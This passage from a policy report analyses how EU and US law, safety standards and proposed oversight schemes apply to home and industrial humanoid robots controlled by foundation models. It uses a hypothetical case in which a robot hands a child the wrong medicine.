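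Mahler points out that the user often decides what a robot does and where it goes, so a manufacturer may struggle to define the permitted tasks in advance. Defining them is harder for a home robot that accepts any spoken request than for a welding arm with a short list of tasks.

Under the Regulation, a notified body (an independent testing organisation approved by a government) must assess any system with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. A camera system that stops a robot arm when someone comes near performs a safety function, but a planning model that chooses which cup to pick up probably doesn't.

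The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. On a narrow reading, it covers only machines that keep learning after sale. That would exclude a network like Figure's Helix if its weights change only when Figure sends a new version. On a broad reading, it covers any behaviour that came from training. The European Commission is preparing guidance, but IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that in October 2026 the drafting group had not fully approved its text on AI safety functions.

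These requirements apply to models that perform safety functions, regardless of who built them. A robot maker that trains its own collision-avoidance network must meet the same requirements as one that uses a supplier's network.

A humanoid robot can meet existing rules. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified Mornine, a humanoid from the Chinese carmaker Chery's robotics unit, under the Machinery Directive. The certificate covers mechanical, electrical and functional safety, but the report does not indicate that TÜV Rheinland tested whether Mornine recognises hazardous substances such as bleach.

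### The 2026 change to the AI Act

The AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component of the product or the product itself, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Providers of high-risk AI must manage its risks, check the training data, keep logs, allow for human oversight and report serious incidents.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, exempts machinery from the direct application of nearly all these duties. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to spare manufacturers two separate assessments of one machine. It adds that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

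From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a robot's learned safety system will therefore be subject to the general machinery rules but not the AI-specific ones. Under the AI Act's original timetable, the AI-specific rules would have applied by August 2027, so the delay is about a year. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act once they exist.

The amendment also redefines "safety component" to include AI whose failure would endanger health and exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. A household robot's planner can fit both descriptions, because the robot might use it to fetch a glass of water as a convenience and to fetch heart medication that someone needs.

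### Standards for robots that can fall

Standards turn general legal duties into tests that an engineer can run. They are usually voluntary, but in the EU a machine that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers. ISO, the international standards body, publishes the main robot standards.

When members proposed a new standard for robots that balance actively, ISO noted that its industrial robot standard did not cover the risks of mobility and its service robot standard did not cover factories. The resulting draft is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. Work on it began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a components supplier that takes part in the work. ISO's draft revision of the service robot standard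 is *Robotics* (2024).

| Standard | Robots it covers | Status | Gap for a home humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | New edition in 2025 | Homes, and the risks of moving around |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry and medicine | 2014 edition; revision still unpublished in April 2026 | Little that is specific to walking |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that balance actively | Committee draft in June 2026 | Homes |
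| China's humanoid standards framework | Humanoids, their parts and their uses | Released in early 2026 | Mostly a plan for standards still to come |

Neither the standard for home robots nor ISO 25785-1, the standard for robots that must actively balance, fully covers a home humanoid. ISO 25785-1 is limited to industrial robots, as is a European version that began in January 2026, listed by DIN, the German standards body. China's framework comes from a committee under its industry ministry and includes a part on safety and ethics. Chinese manufacturers still need the CE mark to sell in Europe.

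IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. Safety stops can rely on this assumption. When a worker opens the gate to a fenced factory arm, for example, a switch signals a safety controller, which cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the arm in place. The stop does not depend on what the arm was doing or which model was moving it, so a badly trained model cannot defeat it.

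ISO 10218 also covers robot arms that share a space with people. It now includes the contact limits that a 2016 specification set for each part of the body, such as 140 newtons of steady force on a hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. An engineer can measure this force with a sensor, regardless of who trained the model.

A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so it falls if the power is cut. A 60-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor would release up to about 530 joules (60 × 9.8 × 0.9) if it fell flat, as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5.4 metres. A toddler beside the robot would be safer if the emergency button delayed cutting the power for a second or two while the robot crouched.

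A robot needs working balance software to make a controlled crouch, so that software becomes part of the emergency stop. In Helix 02, the balance software is a neural network. Safety functions on industrial arms commonly have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Engineers estimate that rate from the known failure rates of simple parts, but a neural network has no such parts. To show the same rate by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 1,000 robots would have to run continuously for 125 days to reach that total, and the manufacturer might have to start again after updating the network.

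The usual method of functional safety therefore fits worst in the layer that almost every humanoid maker builds itself.

### Workplace and consumer law in the United States

The United States has no counterpart to the CE mark for robots. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to protect employees from recognised serious hazards and to follow rules on matters such as machine guards and cutting power during maintenance. If a Figure robot injured a BMW worker in South Carolina, BMW would answer to the workplace regulator, while Figure would mainly face a lawsuit.

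OSHA has no specific standard for robots, but inspectors can use an industry standard, such as the American R15.06, as evidence that a hazard was well known. A factory that ignored the standard would find it hard to claim that nobody had foreseen the danger. The 2025 edition of R15.06 adopted ISO 10218.

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall of a dangerous household robot, but it does not approve robots before sale. A manufacturer must report to the commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably supports the conclusion that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. This duty applies whether the robot uses a rented model or one built in-house. Reporting also depends on the manufacturer recognising the hazard, which is harder when the defect is an occasional misjudgement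 by the robot than when a part breaks repeatedly.

### A home robot that gives a child the wrong medicine

In an invented case, a company sells a walking home robot in Germany in March 2027. In July it sends every robot a new planning model over the internet. In August a father asks his robot to take his daughter her allergy syrup. The robot finds the right cabinet but picks up her grandmother's heart medicine, which comes in a similar bottle. It slows down near the girl, stops at a safe distance and hands her the bottle gently. She drinks some and ends up in hospital.

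| Moment | Main rules in the EU | Main rules if the family lived in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Machinery Regulation or Radio Equipment Directive; General Product Safety Regulation for remaining risks | No federal approval |
| After the update | Continuing duty to correct or recall an unsafe product | Duty to report a known serious hazard |
| After the injury | Accident report; Product Liability Directive | Report to the consumer regulator; lawsuit under state law |

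#### Before sale

A company selling a humanoid for the home has to decide whether the robot is machinery or a household appliance. The law firm SKW Schwarz considers humanoids generally to be machinery. But the EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. Ecovacs' *EU-Declaration of conformity* (2025) describes a floor-cleaning robot as an electrical appliance for household use. The company might describe its humanoid the same way, though a regulator could reply that a robot able to carry hot pans is very different from a vacuum cleaner.

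If the robot counts as machinery, its collision detection may need an outside assessment. The planner probably won't need one, because its job is to fetch things, not to perform a safety function. The planner arguably meets the AI Act's new definition of a safety component, since its failure endangered a child's health. But that makes it high-risk only if machinery law also requires an outside assessment of the planner.

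Classifying the robot as an appliance would probably not make the planner high-risk either. Radio equipment, unlike machinery, remains under the AI Act's direct high-risk rules, but under the amended Act, an outside assessment does not count towards high-risk status if the product needs it only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The General Product Safety Regulation, in force for consumer products since December 2024, comes closest to covering the mistake. It fills gaps in other product laws and requires manufacturers to consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety. A careful company would ask what happens when its robot handles medicines, and might test the planner on lookalike bottles or block requests involving medicines. But the company does this assessment itself, and no EU rule requires a test like ASIMOV. If the company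 marketed the robot for managing medicines, the stricter law on medical devices could apply, so it has a reason to describe the robot as a general helper.

One machinery requirement might have prevented the accident. Mahler notes that a machine of this kind must tell its operator what it plans to do and why. If the robot had announced the name on the bottle, the father could have stopped it. But a robot that announced every action would soon annoy its owners, so the designer still has to decide which actions matter enough to announce.

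#### After the update

The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that makes the machine more dangerous, and that calls for new protective measures such as guards or better stability. The company planned this update, and a guard would not have stopped the robot from gently holding out the wrong bottle. The company can therefore send the new planner to every home without an outside assessment.

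The company is still responsible for the robot's safety. If it learns that the new planner confuses bottles, it must correct the fault and warn the authorities, who can order a recall. But these duties help only once someone has noticed the danger. The company could have noticed it before release by running the old and new planners on the same household requests, but the law does not specifically require this test.

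The records may also be limited. The Machinery Regulation requires data about the decisions of software that performs safety functions to be kept for a year. So the robot would have to record why it slowed down near the girl, but perhaps not why it chose that bottle.

#### After the injury

A manufacturer that learns its consumer product has caused a serious injury in the EU must report the accident to the authorities. The planner is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's duty to report serious incidents would probably not apply.

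The family's main remedy comes from the new Product Liability Directive. EU countries must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date, including this robot. The family has to show that the robot was defective, that the girl was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but it does not have to prove that the company was careless.

The directive counts software as a product, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after sale if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

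The company might reply that it told users in the manual not to use the robot for medicines. A court would have to weigh that warning against the ways people can be expected to use a robot that fetches anything they ask for. In the United States, the family would usually have to prove under state law that the design was defective or the warning inadequate, often with expensive experts and without a comparable presumption.

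The prospect of paying damages also gives the company a reason to test. Suppose its new planner causes ten serious injuries a year across 100,000 robots, each costing €1 million in damages. A €1 million test that prevented half of these injuries would save €5 million in damages in the first year. This incentive works for common, traceable errors, but it is much weaker if families never connect an illness to the robot, or if the company expects to run out of money before the claims arrive.

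### One liable firm or two sets of documents

When a robot maker builds its own foundation model, one firm controls the robot, the model and the logs. If the robot injures someone, the family has an obvious company to sue, and that company cannot blame a model supplier.

Under the new directive, however, the family has a second possible defendant if the robot maker rents its planner. A supplier whose defective software makes a robot unsafe can be liable as the manufacturer of a component, and the family can claim the full amount from either firm. Terms like Google's, which leave the risk with the customer, may settle which company pays in the end, but they cannot limit the child's claim. If a start-up robot maker went bankrupt, the supplier might still be able to pay. The family loses this protection if the robot maker trains its own planner. They may also lose it if the firm adapts a free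 open-source model, because the directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity.

When a robot maker trains its own model, there is also no outside supplier to document the model's abilities and limits. If a supplier's documents had warned that the model misread small labels, the family's lawyer could ask why the maker let the robot handle medicine. Without a supplier, every relevant document comes from the defendant. A court can order the maker to disclose its tests, but if the maker never tested the model on small labels, there will be no results to disclose.

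For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on information and technical access. The Digital Omnibus strengthened this duty, but it no longer applies directly to machinery. The duty is also missing from the list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must carry over into the machinery rules. Unless the Commission adds it, a robot maker that rents a planner will have no right to such an agreement under machinery law, which narrows the difference between renting a planner and building one.

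National product authorities will supervise a robot whether its maker built the planner or uses another company's. The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office, a more specialised regulator, sole supervision of many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, except for AI in products such as machinery and radio equipment. The national authorities have long experience with guards and emergency stops, but much less with models that make decisions, such as choosing between two bottles.

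## Proposals for overseeing models built by robot makers

If a robot picks up the wrong medicine bottle for a child, the harm is the same whether its maker rented, adapted or trained the model that plans its actions. A good rule would therefore require the same evidence of safety in all three cases. A rule that covered only one would leave some robots unchecked and give firms a reason to avoid it by obtaining their models another way.

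### Certifying the whole robot

In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) propose that governments require AI-controlled robots to pass safety tests before public use. Perlo and colleagues doubt that laboratories used to testing materials and locks could evaluate such machines, and suggest that a new national laboratory or private testers could do the work.

Each robot would have a model card describing its training data, its scores on safety benchmarks and the settings its maker designed it for. Regulators could audit the maker and forbid use of the robot outside those settings. Riskier machines would face stricter tests, so an autonomous limousine would need more evidence than a children's toy. The maker would need a certificate whether it built the model itself or obtained it elsewhere. But the scheme depends on reliable tests, and Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that few exist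 for AI in physical machines.

Goemans and colleagues use the term "embodiment gain" for the abilities a model acquires when it controls sensors and motors. They propose that the firm that builds the complete system should have some responsibility for managing the risks, at least when the system can do much more than the model alone. The model's developer would help by publishing a detailed model card and explaining the limits of its own tests.

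Regulators would struggle to pick out the important firms among all those building on AI models. Robot makers should be easier to identify, because someone has to manufacture and ship each machine. A rule requiring a model card for every robot would add the most information about in-house models, which have no outside supplier to document them.

Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, go further and propose requiring permission for each place where a robot works. A laboratory would first test the model on ASIMOV-Agentic, Google DeepMind's safety benchmark, and an independent body would then evaluate the complete robot. Finally, the site's operator would authorise one robot to do one kind of task there. If a care home resident asked such a robot for insulin, it would have to recognise that it was not authorised to give it, decline politely and call a nurse.

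A robot would need at least 400 supervised hours in a care home, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it could work there with little supervision. A robot could therefore pass with one intervention in 400 hours. This is a weak test because, if interventions occur independently, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate would still pass about 41 percent of the time.

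The scheme would also be hard to use in private homes, because Eide and Holt don't accept evidence from institutions for robots used in homes. At the same threshold, someone would have to watch a new household robot for ten 40-hour weeks. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated. Their company, Wybe Labs, developed the certification and authorisation schemes they recommend, so it could profit if regulators adopted them.

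Some robot makers want fewer binding rules. In *Safeguarding America's Humanoid Future*, Agility Robotics asks the US government to favour voluntary standards over "prescriptive regulation". Agility accepts outside testing, and a laboratory recognised by the federal workplace regulator has approved its Digit robot. But voluntary standards can't do much until they are written, and Prather, who led an IEEE study group on humanoids, told The Robot Report that the group's recommendations still had to be turned into standards, test protocols and certification pathways.

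### Safety modules outside the model

A certifier may be unable to show that a large neural network will always behave safely. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting separate safety modules between the network and the motors. More than one kind of module is needed, because a collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife would be dangerous, and a model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision.

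One proposed design has two gates. The decision gate checks the robot's plan and can block it or ask the user what they meant. The action gate checks motor commands and changes any that would exceed a physical limit. Neither gate shares weights or training objectives with the robot's model, and the robot cannot bypass either one. An outside body could therefore audit the gates regardless of who trained the model.

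Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A simple rule against hot objects near children might make it freeze while holding the pan. With the two gates working together, the robot would slow down, keep one metre from the child instead of the usual 0.3 metres, and put the pan on a more distant surface. The decision gate would stop the plan only if the action gate could not keep that distance.

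The example illustrates the design but does not test it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) offers some practical evidence from using a separate observer model in small talk, autism therapy at home and efforts to calm pupils at school. The researchers could change the observer's rules without retraining the main model, but the observer provided no formal guarantee, and the main danger in these settings was a harmful interaction rather than a collision.

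Two models from different companies may also make the same mistakes, because they often learn from similar data. Suppose a planner chooses the wrong medicine bottle once in 10,000 requests, and a separate checker misses one in ten of those errors. The robot then hands over the wrong bottle once in 100,000 requests. If both models misread the same small labels and the checker misses nine errors in ten, the rate is nine in 100,000, hardly better than the ten in 100,000 with no checker. A certifier would have to test the two models together to measure this rate.

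The modules also suit some robots better than others, because Kim and colleagues want them to read explicit plans and commands instead of a network's internal code. Such plans are easy to read in HomeBody, where GPT-6 Astra names each skill and its target. The networks in Figure's Helix exchange only numbers, so the decision gate would have no written plan to check. A regulator could require every robot to state what it is about to pick up and why, but would also have to test whether the robot's movements matched the statement.

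### Testing again after an update

ASTM International and Enterprise Singapore's *White Paper on Embodied AI* (2026) warns that safety assurance "typically ends at deployment", although robots continue to change afterwards. It calls for standards on testing after updates and keeping audit trails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends running targeted tests after minor changes and re-evaluating the whole system when a change affects the robot's core behaviour or exposes people to new hazards. The changes it covers include fine-tuning or replacing the model, recalibrating a sensor and switching cloud services.

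An update can make a robot less safe without making it worse at its job. In a hypothetical case from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), new camera software leaves a robot's success rate at 96 percent but raises the 99th-percentile delay in its control cycle from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past a 100-millisecond deadline. As a result, the robot might react too late to a person stepping in front of it. To catch such problems, the maker would first run the new version without letting it control the motors. It would then compare the new version's unsafe actions, delays and human interventions with the old version's, and release or withdraw the update according to limits it had set in advance.

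*Physical AI* (2026) adds that makers should test an updated model together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback controls. This weakens the case for certifying a safety module once and attaching it to any model. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that engineers may need to recheck only the updated component if its interface with the rest of the system stays the same. Replacing a planner that outputs text could then require less rechecking than replacing one of two components trained together.

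A robot maker that rents a model from a supplier over the internet may not know when the model has changed, unlike a maker that trains its own. A fair rule would require suppliers to announce every change and keep the old version available while makers test the new one. It would also need an exception for urgent repairs, because otherwise a robot with a known fault might have to keep running while its maker tested the fix.

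### Recording and reporting accidents

Regulators have little evidence about how robots injure people. *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to assign responsibility for accidents, draws on only 42 public records, largely from American workplace safety sources and going back to 1984. Workplace records would not normally include a child injured at home. General AI incident databases don't fill the gap, because they rely on voluntary reports and use different definitions, as *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) points out. Li and colleagues expect standardised incident reporting to develop as robots spread.

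*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and make them available to investigators. For robots, Perlo and colleagues propose a "black box" that records the sensor data, and if possible the model's reasoning, from the minutes before an accident. They acknowledge the privacy risk, since the recordings would give hackers another target. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026) proposes an independent monitoring component to produce evidence of how robots behaved, which would make investigators less dependent on the maker's account.

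Logs may show what a robot did but not why. *From Concepts to Actual Causes* (2026) describes a method that replays an incident in a simulator and looks for the cause inside the model. It assumes that investigators can reproduce the incident exactly, which would be difficult in a cluttered kitchen. They would also need access to the model's internal workings, which a robot maker could provide if it trained the model itself but not if it rents a hosted one. Reporting rules would therefore have to give investigators access to the supplier as well, or rented models would be examined less closely.

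Penalties also affect what people report. Under Eide and Holt's scheme, a near miss automatically suspends a robot's permission to work. This could prevent an accident, but it would also give a busy site manager a reason not to record the near miss.

### Duties on the developer as a whole

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models or uses. That would avoid both compute thresholds and disputes over when a modified model counts as new. The law might require a developer to report regularly on any dangerous abilities it found in any of its models, and to appoint a chief risk officer or hire outside auditors.

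Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering firms that spend more than $1 billion a year on relevant AI research and development. A firm might try to stay under this threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but they note that other areas of law already treat related companies as one. They have no good answer for dangerous models built by smaller firms.

Figure could meet the spending test, since it planned to spend over $1 billion on data and computing in a year. But the suggested definition covers research on models meant to perform a wide range of "intellectual tasks", and Figure could argue that folding towels is not an intellectual task. A small robot maker that trained its own planner would not meet the spending test. If it rented Astra, its planner would come from a covered developer, so the proposal does not apply equally to robots with rented and in-house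 models.

Lawfare reports that the White House is considering a self-regulatory body for AI. That body would have the same limitation if its rules bound only frontier developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan designed their proposal for the risks of the most advanced AI, so it would be unfair to expect it to prevent kitchen accidents. Goemans and colleagues add that rules for whole companies can favour established firms and turn into box-ticking.

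### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Same duties for bought, adapted and built models? | What equal treatment would require |
|---|---|---|
| Certification of the complete robot | Yes | Access to evidence that the supplier holds |
| Permission for each site | Yes, though robots that learn across a fleet face tighter limits | The same limits on learning by a supplier's model |
| Separate safety modules | Yes in principle, but harder for jointly trained networks | A readable plan from every robot |
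| Testing after updates | Only if the maker learns of every change | Notice from suppliers and access to old versions |
| Incident reporting | Only if investigators can examine the model | Powers that extend to suppliers |
| Duties on large developers | No | Separate rules for smaller robot makers |

Certifying the complete robot comes closest to treating companies that build their own models and companies that buy them equally, especially if suppliers have to share information with the certifier. Certification could include safety modules and tests after updates.

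### Costs and side effects

Unequal rules could change which firms build their own models. In the toy model from the section on economic theory, a robot maker breaks even on training its own model at 40,000 robots a year. If a law cost each robot maker that trained its own model $20 million a year, the break-even point would rise to 48,000. If the law applied only to model suppliers and they raised their fees by $500 per robot, the break-even point would fall to about 33,300. A law that cost every robot maker $20 million a year, whether or not it trained its own model, would leave the break-even point at 40,000.

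Such a duty would still hurt small firms. It would cost $20,000 per robot for a firm selling 1,000 a year, but only $200 for one selling 100,000. Exempting small makers would leave out robots that can injure people just as badly. It would be better to match the tests to the danger, as Perlo and colleagues propose, and to let several makers share the cost of certifying one safety module.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) analyses how exemptions for open-weight models affect a developer's decision to release a model and the effort another firm puts into fine-tuning it.

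A weak rule can reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a supplier that gives a model some level of safety and a second firm, here the robot maker, that can raise it. Suppose customers pay 2 for each unit of final safety, the firms split this revenue equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.5, so final safety is 1. The supplier receives 1 and spends 0.25, leaving a profit of 0.75.

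If a regulator requires the robot maker to reach a final safety level of 0.8, the supplier can add nothing, leave all the work to the robot maker, and collect 0.8 at no cost. The supplier prefers this to a profit of 0.75, so it contributes nothing and final safety falls from 1 to 0.8. The robot maker still earns 0.16, so it stays in the market. Requiring the supplier to contribute at least 0.5 would restore the original level. Laufer and colleagues find more generally that suitable standards for both firms work better than a rule for either alone.

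*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that suppliers have some reason to invest in safety even without regulation, because customers who bear the cost of failures will pay more for a safer model. Audits and fines can increase that investment, but they also reduce the profit from adopting AI and may slow its spread.

Laufer and colleagues' model does not include a robot maker that builds its own foundation model. In the example above, such a firm would add 1 at each stage and reach a final safety level of 2, because it would keep all the revenue from every improvement. This assumes the firm is as good at each stage as a specialist, and that customers can tell how safe its robots are. Families cannot inspect a planning model, so without certification or public accident reports they have little reason to pay more for a safer robot.
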